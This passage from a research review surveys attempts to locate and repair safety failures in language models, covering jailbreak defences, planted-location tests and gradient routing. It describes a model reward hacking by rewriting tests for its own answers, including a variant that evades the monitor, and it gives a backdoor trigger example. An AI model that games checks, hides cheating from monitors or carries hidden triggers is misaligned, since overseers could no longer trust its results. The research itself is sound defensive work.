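LED and DINM have different training objectives. LED trains the model to favour a refusal at layers 29, 30 and 31. Editing the last layer can't change what earlier layers compute, so it would suit LED poorly even if it worked very well for another method. DINM trains only the final output, so it doesn't have this restriction.

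LED also used more data, with 200 harmful prompts and safe replies, while DINM used one jailbreak. One example may be enough for an edit to the last layer, which can directly make the wording of a refusal more likely. An edit to an early layer may need more examples because it has to change something that many later layers respond to. Neither study tested this by varying the amount of data at each layer.

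The model versions may differ too. Wang and colleagues used Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model not trained to follow instructions. Zhao, Li and colleagues don't state their version, but an example in their paper shows it refusing a harmful request. Removing layers can reveal safety layers only in a model that already refuses, and a base model may have little refusal mechanism for an early edit to strengthen. A difference in versions can't be the whole explanation, though, because both repairs worked in an aligned Llama-2-7B, LED by editing layers 4 to 6 and 13 to 15, and DINM mostly by editing layer 29.

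The results conflict most directly in the middle of the network, where the two studies edited nearly the same layer of Mistral. LED's edit to layer 13 cut the ASR from 96% to 25%. DINM's edit to layer 15 (layer 14 in LED's numbering) raised the share of safe replies by only five percentage points over the added instruction. Since the layers are neighbours, the gap must come mainly from differences in the edits, data, models or tests.

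The two results are probably compatible, because the best layer to edit depends on the edit as well as on the model. This makes localization less useful, since a developer who found the best layer for one edit would have to search again for the next. To separate the effect of the edit from that of the model, researchers would need to apply both edits at every layer of one model, with the same data and the same attacks.

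### Safe replies that are only repetition

The two studies also measure success differently, and DINM's classifier can label nonsense as safe. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* that many supposedly safe replies from edited models were strings such as "Car. Car. Car. Car". They call this pseudo-detoxification.

One study applied the editing method DINM to six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and counted both unsafe and repetitive replies. In a test with 50 jailbreaks, the edit removed nearly all the unsafe replies, but Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B then produced almost nothing but repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe replies without noticeable repetition.

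Dong and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times higher in that test, so it doesn't show that DINM's original results for Mistral were mostly nonsense. At lower rates, the replies were less repetitive, but more of them remained unsafe. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their edited models tend to repeat themselves, and in their comparison of layers, fluency was lowest after the edit to layer 32, the last layer. That layer's apparent advantage could therefore come partly from broken text that the classifier accepted as safe. Edits to the last layer can easily cause such damage because no later layer can correct it.

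To test the method more fairly, Dong and colleagues tuned the learning rate and number of steps for each model to minimise unsafe and repetitive replies together. They then edited each model with ten jailbreaks in turn, fewer than a developer would usually want to fix, and tested it on all ten after every edit. Llama-2-7B was the only model in which failures fell steadily, as they should if the edits work together. Repetition increased in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. In Ministral-8B, the edits seemed to interfere with one another, and unsafe replies became more common. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after the eighth edit.

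In most models, the benefits of an English edit also largely disappeared when the researchers translated the attacks. Qwen2-7B was again the exception. An edit in English reduced its unsafe replies to English prompts from 84 to 7 out of 100, and a later check by human raters gave similar figures. English edits also reduced its unsafe replies to Chinese versions of the prompts from 86 to 3.

The study compared DINM with FT-M, a fine-tuning method that does not try to locate harmful behaviour. In Qwen2-7B, FT-M left 31 unsafe replies in English and DINM left 7. This is weak evidence for DINM's choice of layer, because the methods also train differently and Dong and colleagues did not try DINM at other layers.

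### Training selected safety neurons

Zhao, Ke and Huang (2025), in *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons*, located much smaller parts of the network. Their repair, SafeTuning, scores each MLP neuron by multiplying its activation $a$ by the length of the vector $r$ that it writes to the residual stream:

$$c = a \times \lVert r \rVert$$

SafeTuning selects the neurons that score in the top 3% of their layer on harmful prompts, then discards those that also score highly on harmless ones. The researchers steered the remaining neurons to make the model refuse 300 harmful requests, then used those refusals as training data. During training, they updated only these neurons and the weights that activate them.

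They tested the repair against four kinds of jailbreak. The average attack success rate fell from 66% to 5% in Vicuna-7B and from 20% to 0.5% in Llama-2-7B-chat. To check general ability, they used another language model to compare each repaired model's replies to 200 ordinary prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. Llama-2's win rate barely changed from before the repair, but Vicuna's fell from 61.5% to 54.1%. A sample of 200 is too small to tell how much of that drop was chance.

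When the researchers kept the shared neurons instead of discarding them, Llama-2's average attack success rate was 9% rather than 0.5%, and its replies to harmless questions broke down into repeated formatting marks. This fits the earlier finding that safety neurons are a better target for training if they aren't also used for general tasks.

However, the study doesn't report training an equal number of random neurons. It compared SafeTuning with four defences that add safety reminders or examples to the prompt, filter unusual prompts, or adjust the model's output probabilities, so these comparisons don't show whether the choice of neurons mattered. Another set of neurons might have done equally well if trained on the same refusals, since optimised edits at random attention heads have worked well for truthfulness.

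The harmful requests in the test were not in the training data, which is some evidence that the repair generalises. But the attack prompts came ready-made from a public benchmark, and a real attacker could look for new prompts that work on the repaired model. The tests of LED and DINM have a similar gap. The LED tests used five kinds of attack, and the DINM tests used attack templates that were not used in the edit, but neither paper describes attacks designed to defeat the repair.

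### Skipping layers that react to a jailbreak

A repair can also target different layers for different prompts. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained a classifier for each layer to distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts. The classifiers used features extracted by tensor decomposition, which summarises a large block of numbers as a sum of simple patterns. For each new prompt, every classifier estimates the probability that the prompt is a jailbreak, and the model skips any layer where the estimate exceeds 0.7.

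The test used a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose refusal behaviour had already been removed, so that any improvement would not come from earlier safety training. The model gave no harmful answer to 78 of 100 jailbreaks and answered 94 of 100 harmless prompts appropriately. Skipping only the attention blocks stopped 61 jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks that still worked used role play or gave the model a new persona.

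The figure of 78 is hard to interpret because truncated, repetitive and incoherent replies to a jailbreak counted as successes. Dong and colleagues found the same problem with DINM, but here it is part of the definition of success. The paper also doesn't report how many of the jailbreaks worked when the model skipped no layers, or the results of skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers.

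The 94 appropriate answers to harmless prompts mostly reflect how well the classifiers work, because the model skips few layers or none when the classifiers recognise a prompt as harmless. This result therefore doesn't show that skipping layers is harmless. Once the classifiers have identified a jailbreak, a developer could have the system refuse without deciding which layers to skip. Kadali and Papalexakis say that a layer where jailbreaks are easy to detect does not necessarily cause them to succeed.

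The jailbreaks came from collections of prompts that people shared online. The researchers did not test attacks that use an algorithm to search for a successful prompt, and they suggest that defending against those would require adding examples to the training data.

### Removing heads that suppress refusal

Most repairs are meant to strengthen refusal, but a model may also contain parts that suppress it. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for such parts in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a probe to predict from a model's hidden state whether the model would refuse. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Well-aligned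 models showed little or no drop.

The tokens at the cliff are nearly the same every time, so the researchers suspected that attention heads were bringing in information from earlier in the text. They scored each head by applying the probe to what that head alone adds to the residual stream at the cliff:

$$s = w \cdot \Delta h + b$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the head's contribution, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and bias. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, had strongly negative scores. The score ignores any effect a head has through later layers, so the researchers also scaled down these heads' outputs and tested the models again. Removing about 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 10% in poorly aligned models.

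They measured this on two sets of harmful prompts, JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak. They trained the probe on examples of refusal from a different collection, so the test didn't reuse the probe's training data. But the models tested still recognise harmful requests while they reason, and removing these heads would probably do little for a model that doesn't.

The researchers also reduced the cliff without editing any heads, by cutting the reasoning short and forcing the model to answer. The model then refused more often. This suggests that the heads are one part of a longer process that depends on what the model has written.

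For a lasting repair, Yin and colleagues used the cliff to choose training examples rather than weights to edit. They fine-tuned the models on the examples with the largest difference between the average refusal score before the drop and the score at the end. With 1.7% of the usual safety training data, this made the models about as safe as training on all of it. Locating a failure can therefore help repair it even if it doesn't determine which part of the network to change.

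### Restoring 17 heads after harmful fine-tuning

An exploratory experiment published on an online forum in 2026 tried to repair a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to give bad medical advice after being fine-tuned on examples of it. The experimenter divided the model into 1,008 parts (attention heads and slices of MLP blocks) and searched for a set whose activations could be replaced with those of the original model. The search added one part at a time and kept it only if the answers to medical questions improved without too much change on a science test. It ended with 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19.

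With these heads restored, 27 of 36 answers to new medical questions were safe and 1 was unsafe. The fine-tuned model had given 3 safe answers and 29 unsafe ones, and the original model had given 30 safe answers and 1 unsafe one. Accuracy on the science test stayed at 100%. Showing the fine-tuned model three examples of safe answers in the prompt also worked fairly well, with 23 safe answers and 9 unsafe ones.

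The experiment included a random control only for multiple-choice questions. Restoring the selected heads increased the model's preference for safe answers by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for restoring 17 random parts. But restoring the selected heads also increased its preference for correct answers on the science test by 4.3 logits, so some of the improvement may not have been specific to medical advice. The random parts are also a weak control because, unlike the selected heads, they weren't chosen by a search.

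The weights that fine-tuning had changed were a poor guide to where the repair worked. Fine-tuning had altered only MLP blocks, but the search selected only attention heads, even though it could have chosen MLP slices. Across all the parts, how much fine-tuning had changed a part correlated slightly negatively (−0.17) with how much that part affected the behaviour. The method also worked in Llama-3.1-8B, but only after the experimenter loosened a limit that had suited Qwen. Restoring 14 parts then raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30.

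The samples are small and come from one fine-tuned version of each model, and the experiment did not test jailbreaks. The repair copies activations and makes no permanent change to the weights, so the original model has to run alongside the fine-tuned one.

The same experimenter compared probes with interventions on personality traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Probes detected the traits best at layers 20 and 21. To find which layers mattered for behaviour, the experimenter damaged a layer by storing its weights at very low precision, then measured how much the trait weakened compared with performance on an unrelated test. The experimenter estimated that the layers that mattered were about six layers away from those where probes worked best.

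## Tests in which the true location was planted

When two methods point to different parts of a network, as probing and damaging layers did for personality traits, researchers usually can't tell which is right, because nobody knows where training put the behaviour. *LACUNA*, which introduces a test for unlearning methods, points out that checking a new method against an established one is circular, because both could be wrong.

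To test a localization method, researchers can let only chosen weights learn a new piece of information, then check whether the method finds those weights. Lee and colleagues planted facts this way to test unlearning. Other studies have used the approach to measure localization accuracy directly.

### Sentences written into known neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of a model, picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the value vectors in its MLP blocks, and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. Each value vector belongs to one neuron, so they knew which neurons a localization method should find.

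The tests covered five localization methods. Hard Concrete and Slimming learn a switch or dial for every neuron at once, to find a small set of neurons that is enough for the model to recite the sentence. Zero-Out removes one neuron at a time. Integrated Gradients adds up a neuron's gradients as its activation rises from zero to its normal value. The Activations method multiplies a neuron's activation by the length of the vector that the neuron writes.

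The table shows recall, the share of the trained neurons that each method found. Each method selected as many neurons as the researchers had trained, so recall is also the share of the selected neurons that had been trained.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, 1% trained | Pythia-6.9B, 1% trained | GPT-2 XL, 0.1% trained | Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.7% | 36.8% | 47.5% | 46.4% |
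| Slimming | 19.3% | 39.9% | 35.4% | 48.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.3% | 12.8% | 13.8% | 29.3% |
| Zero-Out | 4.1% | – | 14.3% | – |
| Activations | 2.1% | 7.9% | 7.5% | 34.0% |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Every method did much better than chance, but even the best were wrong about half the time or more. The highest score in any of the four models was 59%, in the smallest GPT-2. When the methods could select five times as many neurons, Hard Concrete found between 48% and 94% of the right ones, but most of the neurons it selected were wrong.

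These results are relevant to the safety studies because some of the methods are similar. SafeTuning starts by scoring neurons in almost the same way as Activations, usually the weakest method here, and SafeSeek learns switches, as Hard Concrete does. Chang and colleagues think the switch methods did best because they consider many neurons together, while the others score each neuron separately.

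The true accuracy may be somewhat higher than the table shows, because some of the trained neurons may contribute nothing to the memory, and a method would be right to leave them out. Chang and colleagues suggest that trained neurons are less likely to be irrelevant when there are fewer of them, and recall was indeed higher when they trained 0.1% of neurons than when they trained 1%.

### Personal details hidden in scattered weights

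*LACUNA* tests whether unlearning methods change the weights that hold the information they are supposed to remove. The researchers continued the pretraining of two open models, OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-3 7B, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, leaving out the last two layers and a few other parts. When the model trained on a person from group $g$, each weight $\theta_i$ changed by

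$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta \, m_i^{(g)} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the training loss, and $m_i^{(g)}$ is 1 for the group's own weights and 0 for all others. (The actual optimiser is more complicated, but the mask works the same way.) Ordinary text updated every weight, which preserved the models' general abilities. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models failed to memorise the details reliably.

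The task was to make the models forget people in three of the groups and remember those in the other three. The researchers compared four methods:

- **AlphaEdit**, a successor to ROME and MEMIT, edits MLP output matrices in a few early-to-middle layers.
- **MemFlex** uses gradients to choose which modules to train.
- **SimNPO** trains the whole model to make the unwanted answers unlikely, without locating anything.
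- **OracleGrad** is a simple training method that is given the true location and changes only those weights.

They measured precision with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other weight. A weight's score reflects how the method changed it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives the results for email addresses. "Still right" is the share of the answer's tokens that the model continued to get right.

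| Method | AUC | Unwanted emails still right, 1B | Unwanted emails still right, 7B | Change in MMLU score, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.512–0.515 | 17.7% | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.911–0.915 | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.5 |

The low precision scores are weaker evidence against the methods than they appear. The planted weights are scattered individually, so every attention head, neuron and layer open to planting contains roughly the same share of them, and a method that selects whole components will score about 0.5 however good it is. The researchers found no higher precision inside the components that AlphaEdit and MemFlex selected, but AlphaEdit makes broad changes to a matrix and could hardly pick out scattered weights. They also took AlphaEdit's layers from earlier work instead of running causal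 tracing themselves. In preliminary trials, planting the details in whole heads and neurons worked about as well as scattering them, and such a test would be fairer to most localization methods.

Removing the answers did not require precise targeting. The study covers four kinds of personal detail in two models. In seven of the eight comparisons, MemFlex removed the unwanted answers at least as well as OracleGrad or came within 0.3 percentage points of it, although its precision was no better than chance. OracleGrad was better mainly at preserving the answers that the model was supposed to keep. Their average probability was between 0% and 34% after MemFlex, compared with over 99% after OracleGrad. SimNPO lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points.

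The researchers tested whether the removal lasted by fine-tuning the edited models on other people's details, then prompting them 200 times about each of 100 forgotten people. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, followed by SimNPO, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many. The researchers conclude that precise edits erase information rather than hide it. However, SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad for phone and driver's licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model.

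OracleGrad also uses a different training objective from the other methods, so its results don't isolate the value of knowing the location. A better control would apply the same objective to an equal number of randomly chosen weights. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison and found no significant difference, but they didn't test whether the facts came back after further training.

### Confining a capability to a removable part

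*LACUNA* plants information using a form of gradient routing, which *Gradient Routing* (2024) defines as masking gradients to control which parts of a network learn from which data. If those parts are spare, a developer can delete them after training and see whether the capability they learned disappears.

The closest test to a safety failure involves reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that let it cheat by rewriting the test for its own answer. They added two sets of neurons to every MLP block, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor flagged the most obvious kind of cheating. Flagged attempts updated only the neurons to be deleted, while all other attempts updated both sets. They also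 trained the model, without the deletable neurons, on coding problems that offered no way to cheat.

The trained model cheated on up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the chosen neurons reduced this to nearly zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more of the cheat-proof puzzles than it had before training. When the researchers let every attempt update both sets of neurons and then deleted one set, the model cheated about 22% of the time. The comparison is good evidence that routing put the cheating in the deleted neurons. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts instead, the model learned a kind of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect and used it about 26% of the time.

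In a coding test with Qwen3-32B, Ward and colleagues told the models to cheat. The routed model cheated on none of the 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for the original model and 80% for one trained on the same data without routing. They ran the training only once for each method. They also note that useful skills can end up in the deleted neurons, and that cheating can persist if the undetected kind differs too much from the kind the monitor catches.

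Similar experiments suggest that knowledge can be removed thoroughly. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and directed biology articles to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. After they set those parts to zero, the model took 350 steps of fine-tuning on biology to match an ordinary one, as many as a model trained without articles on biology and related subjects. With a standard unlearning method applied after training, it took only 50 steps.

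Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave models separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on that subject's data. When only half the data was labelled, deletion left the model as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. Filtering out the labelled data was less effective, leaving the model as good as an ordinary one after 85% of its training. Roland and colleagues think that once a module specialises in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. Shilov and colleagues found direct signs of this, since unlabelled examples mostly updated the parts of the model reserved for their subject.

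However, routing information to one place doesn't always keep all of it there. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) assigned each of about six million Wikipedia articles its own combination of 100 neurons per layer, drawn from a pool of 8,000. Another 500 neurons per layer were active for every article. Switching off an article's neurons removed most facts that appeared only in that article, but not facts that other articles also contained. This closely matched the effect of retraining without the article, as the method should, but it means that even a planted location holds only what is specific to its source.

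These experiments show that removing a known part of a network can remove a capability, but they don't show that anyone could have found that part after training. The training also prepared the rest of the network to work without it. Shilov and colleagues, for example, switched that part off while training on some of the ordinary text. Removing an equally important part of a normal model would probably do more damage. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes Roland and colleagues' results as preliminary and says the company has not used the method in its production models. It adds that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

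### Whether planted locations are realistic

None of these studies planted a jailbreak or a refusal in known weights. The nearest equivalent is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific phrase triggers. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model answers questions correctly unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests.

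Researchers who plant backdoors usually choose the behaviour but not its location, so they have to search for the location afterwards. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that replacing one type of MLP matrix in four layers with the same matrices from a clean model cut a backdoor's success rate from 73.3% to 3.3%. Those matrices had grown less than the other two types in the MLP block, so the size of the change was a poor guide to where patching worked. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that flattening a single attention head in certain layers lowered success rates by 38% to 60%. Both results show where an intervention works, but neither can be checked against a known location.

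Planted behaviours may also be more separate from the model's other computations than natural ones are, but the evidence from backdoors conflicts. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that a planted trigger's signal travels through a separate set of directions, unlike computations the model learned naturally. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that triggers planted during pretraining use the same components the model normally uses.

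Chang and colleagues also tested their methods on text that models had memorised in ordinary pretraining. They didn't know where the models stored this text, so they removed the neurons each method chose and measured what the model forgot. The five methods ranked in the same order as in the planted test. This is more encouraging than the results for software, where rankings on artificial bugs did not carry over to real ones.

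Removing memorised text was less precise than the planted test would suggest, though. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete chose lowered accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on the target text and by 14.7 points on other memorised texts. In GPT-2 XL, removing one postal address damaged the model's memory of others. The method may have chosen some wrong neurons, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts. The planted test could not detect such sharing, because each copy of the model learned only one new sentence.

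A planted location can also be harder to find than a natural one. Ordinary training probably stores new information partly in components that already handle similar information, a pattern that a localization method could use. *LACUNA*'s randomly scattered weights have no such pattern, so its scores could underestimate how precisely the same methods target information a model learned naturally.

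## Whether a location can predict the outcome of an edit in advance

Researchers who plant a behaviour have a known location to check against, but a developer repairing an ordinary model does not. The developer must decide before training whether to change only the located part or the whole model. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) tested whether measurements of a located failure can settle this choice. They located the same failure in five models and edited each one. Before seeing the results for the last three, they wrote down which edits they expected to succeed. The failure was an AI agent asking a needless question, not a jailbreak, so the study bears only indirectly on safety repairs.

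### An agent that asks needless questions

In each test, the model sees a one-line request, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a list of three items. It must either name the item to act on or ask one question. Each request appears twice, once with a list where only one item fits and once with a list where the request is ambiguous and a question is appropriate.

The failure is asking for clarification when only one item fits the request. Phi-4 did this on 36% of clear requests, and the other four models did it on 84% to 90%. A fixed rule with access to the correct item labelled the failures, and human annotators closely agreed with its labels.

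The method compares clear requests where the model asked with those where it acted, so it needs models that do both. Only five of thirteen candidate families qualified. Most of the others always asked, never asked or could not keep to the reply format. The results may not extend to failures that happen every time.

### One direction at one layer

At each layer, Zavattari and colleagues trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would ask. The probe supplies a direction $d$. They then shifted the activation $h$ along $d$ and left everything else unchanged:

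$$h' = h + (c - h \cdot d)\,d, \qquad c = \mu_{\text{act}} + (\mu_{\text{act}} - \mu_{\text{ask}})$$

Here $\mu_{\text{act}}$ and $\mu_{\text{ask}}$ are the average positions along $d$ when the model acted and when it asked. If these were 2 and 5, the shift would move the activation to −1, which is past the acting average by the full gap of 3. A milder version would move it only to the acting average, 2.

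The layer was chosen using training examples and tested once on new ones. The table shows how often the shift made the model act instead of asking a needless question.

| Model | Depth of chosen layer | Full shift | Milder shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 97% | 20% |
| gemma-2-2b | 81% | 83% | 12% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 72% | 20% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 95% | 16% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 100% | 75% |

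The full shift flipped 72% to 100% of the failures, but its depth varied between models from 55% to 81% of the way through the network, so a developer could not have reused one model's location in another.

Shifting the activation along random directions never flipped more than 1 of 74 failures at any layer. However, the researchers used only the milder shift for random directions, and it barely moved the activation because the asking and acting averages are nearly the same along a random direction. The control shows that the procedure itself doesn't cause flips, but it doesn't establish whether an equally large push in a random direction would.

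They also tried a style direction, the difference between the model's activations when it is told always to ask and when it is told never to ask. With the milder shift in Qwen, the style direction flipped 5 of 74 failures, while the probe's direction flipped 15. In gemma, the style direction flipped all 76, while the probe's flipped 9. The probe had therefore found a layer where gemma's decision could be changed, but not the best direction for changing it.

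Probes could also detect the decision in layers where changing it had no effect. In Qwen, the shift flipped no failures at layers 12 and 20, 23% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 28. A separate ambiguity probe showed that four of the models represented the request as clear but still asked for clarification. Changing this ambiguity signal in Qwen and gemma flipped at most one failure. Training these models to recognise ambiguity better would probably not have helped much.

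### Training only the located layers

The shift has to be applied every time the model runs, so Zavattari and colleagues tried to make the correction permanent. They trained two LoRA edits on the same corrected examples, mixed with the model's own good replies. One edit could change only a band of layers around the located layer (8 of 36 layers in Qwen), while the other could change every layer.

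To pass, an edit had to at least halve both the number of times a simulated supervisor intervened and the supervisor's total burden. It could lose at most 10 of about 100 appropriate questions and 5 points on a test of general ability. For $N$ requests, of which the supervisor watches $W$ and intervenes in $I$, the burden is

$$B = \frac{W + 2I}{N}$$

In one run with the unedited Phi-4, the supervisor watched 61 of 200 requests and intervened in 10, a burden of 0.405. The table shows how many runs passed all four criteria.

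| Model | Located layers only | All layers | Main reason for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | All-layer edit lost 11 to 14 appropriate questions |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Confined edit never asked anything |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Confined edit lost 12 to 15 appropriate questions |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Confined edit lost 51 to 92; all-layer edit lost 15 once |
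| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Confined edit did not reduce the burden enough |

Training all layers passed 9 of the 13 runs, and all 9 were among the 10 runs on models other than Qwen. The confined edit passed 4 of the 13, so a developer who ignored the locations would usually have done better.

Qwen is an exception, since the confined edit cut the burden by 84% to 86% in all three runs. The model also passed both times the researchers retrained it with new random seeds, although one retrained model was exactly at the limit for lost questions. But this doesn't show that the location was responsible, because the study compared the confined edit with all-layer training, not with training an equally narrow band elsewhere. Qwen may simply have benefited from having fewer layers to change.

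Some verdicts also depend on where the researchers set the limit. If they had allowed a loss of 15 appropriate questions instead of 10, all-layer training would have passed on Qwen. The confined edit would fail on gemma and Mistral-Nemo under any reasonable limit.

### Two rules for predicting the winner

After testing the first two models, Qwen and gemma, Zavattari and colleagues looked for a measurement that would have predicted which edit would work better. The angle between the probe's direction and the style direction seemed promising. Its cosine was about 0.12 in Qwen, where the directions were almost unrelated, and 0.52 in gemma, where they overlapped. They reasoned that a confined edit could change the decision cleanly only if the decision was separate from style. They therefore predicted that the confined edit would work better in models with a low cosine, and all-layer training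 in models with a high one.

OLMo-3 had the lowest cosine, 0.07. The rule predicted that the confined edit would pass and that all-layer training would lose too many appropriate questions. The opposite happened, and two more runs gave the same result.

The researchers then noticed that the located layer was at 53% of OLMo-3's depth, compared with about 80% in Qwen and gemma. They suggested that later layers might undo an edit made in the middle of the network, and wrote down a revised rule predicting that edits confined to the middle would lose too many appropriate questions. Both the original and revised rules correctly predicted that the confined edit would fail in Mistral-Nemo.

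Phi-4 was the deciding case because the geometry rule predicted that the confined edit would pass, while the depth rule predicted that it would lose too many questions. In the first run, the edit lost only 9 questions, contrary to the depth rule, but reduced the burden by just 28%, contrary to the geometry rule. The researchers had agreed in advance that the result would decide between the rules if their predictions differed, and that they would stop if both rules made the same wrong prediction. They had not planned for different predictions that were both wrong, but they stopped there too and did not propose a third rule.

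The evidence against the depth rule is weaker than the evidence against the geometry rule. In the second Phi-4 run, the confined edit lost 11 questions, as the depth rule predicted. In the third, it passed everything, as the geometry rule predicted. The conclusion about Phi-4 depended on which run came first. It was also sensitive to small changes, because Phi-4 asked few needless questions to begin with and most of its burden came from watching. The confined edit removed 61% to 91% of all failures, including those the supervisor missed.

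The depth measurement was also unstable. When the researchers later chose OLMo-3's layer using only training examples, the layer's depth changed from 53% to 66%. At that depth, the depth rule would have made no prediction for the model.

The researchers recorded their predictions in their own notes, not in a public registry, so outsiders can't confirm when they were written. For the first two of the three models used to test the rules, they wrote the notes minutes after training started but before there were results. These weaknesses matter less because the predictions failed, and researchers have little reason to invent rules that fail. The study covered only five models, which is enough to show that these rules are unreliable but not to rule out every other measurement.

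### Learning a correction without learning when to apply it

The edits that failed most badly stopped the models from asking necessary questions as well as needless ones. After the confined edit, gemma acted on all 100 clear requests and all 100 ambiguous ones. A test that used only clear requests would have given it a perfect score.

Zavattari and colleagues varied the number of layers that the edit could change. With three of Gemma's 26 layers, the model could not learn the corrections. With 8 to 12, it learned never to ask for clarification. It learned to act on clear requests and keep asking about ambiguous ones only with 18 layers (69% of the network). In Qwen, eight of 36 layers were enough, but three were not. A successful edit to a few layers may therefore have taught the model only the simpler behaviour, so a developer needs to test cases where the old behaviour was right. The equivalent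 for jailbreaks would be a repair that makes a model refuse harmless requests.

The researchers had more success when they specified the condition themselves. In Qwen, they applied the shift only when one probe indicated that the request was clear and the other indicated that the model was about to ask a question. In three runs, total failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 per 200 requests to 24, 17 and 16, and the model lost only 2 to 4 of about 93 appropriate questions. Telling the model in its prompt not to ask unnecessary questions increased the number of interventions each time.

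With the same condition in gemma, the style direction reduced the burden by 89% and the probe's direction reduced it by 63%. Knowing when to intervene was therefore useful even though the probe hadn't found the best direction. This may also help explain why a location that works for steering can fail for a weight edit, which has to learn the condition as well as the change.

### A prediction that came closer

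Other researchers have had more success in predicting where an edit will stop working. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) gave models short programs such as "A = apple, B = A" and asked for the value of B. Unedited models reliably follow only a few such lines. A small LoRA at one early layer of Qwen3-8B raised accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%.

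When the edit was moved from layer 20 to layer 21, the longest chain that the model could reliably follow fell from 20.5 lines to 5.2. The edit only starts a process that the middle layers carry out, so enough of those layers have to come after it.

Jin and colleagues predicted this limit without training any edits, by using activation patching on the original model. They changed which earlier variable a line referred to, then restored the original activation at that line, one layer at a time. They took the limit to be the first layer where restoring the activation recovered less than half of the effect, because the information had by then moved to other tokens.

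They fixed the rule before testing four new models. For three of them, the prediction was within one layer of the observed range, which was the agreed tolerance. For OLMo-3-32B, it was five layers from the middle of its observed range. The average error was 2.25 layers, compared with 3.45 for guessing the layer 45% of the way through the network.

Across all nine models in the study, however, patching did no better than always guessing 48%, with average errors of 2.22 and 2.27 layers. The researchers chose 48% after seeing the results, which gave that guess an unfair advantage. Even so, patching mainly narrows the range of layers to try. It also predicts only where one kind of edit stops working, which is easier than predicting which of two edits will have fewer side effects.

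### A failure that was not in the weights

Zavattari and colleagues originally planned to study a different failure. In 45% to 67% of cases, three models asked an appropriate question, received the answer and then asked again. Before looking inside the models, the researchers checked the text the agents received and found that the software had left each agent's own earlier question out of the next prompt. When they put it back, the repeated questions disappeared in both models they tested, Qwen and gemma.

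Localization alone might not have revealed the software fault behind the repeated question. Researchers could still have found layers where an intervention stopped the repetition, and could have trained the model not to ask twice. That would have left the fault in place and might have prevented the model from asking a necessary follow-up question.

The same failure later came from the weights instead of the prompt. After all-layer training on needless questions, Qwen asked again in 9 to 15 of 100 cases even though the corrected prompt included its earlier question. Failures that look the same from outside can therefore need different repairs, and correcting the prompt is usually a much easier one to try first.

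### Circuits that move during training

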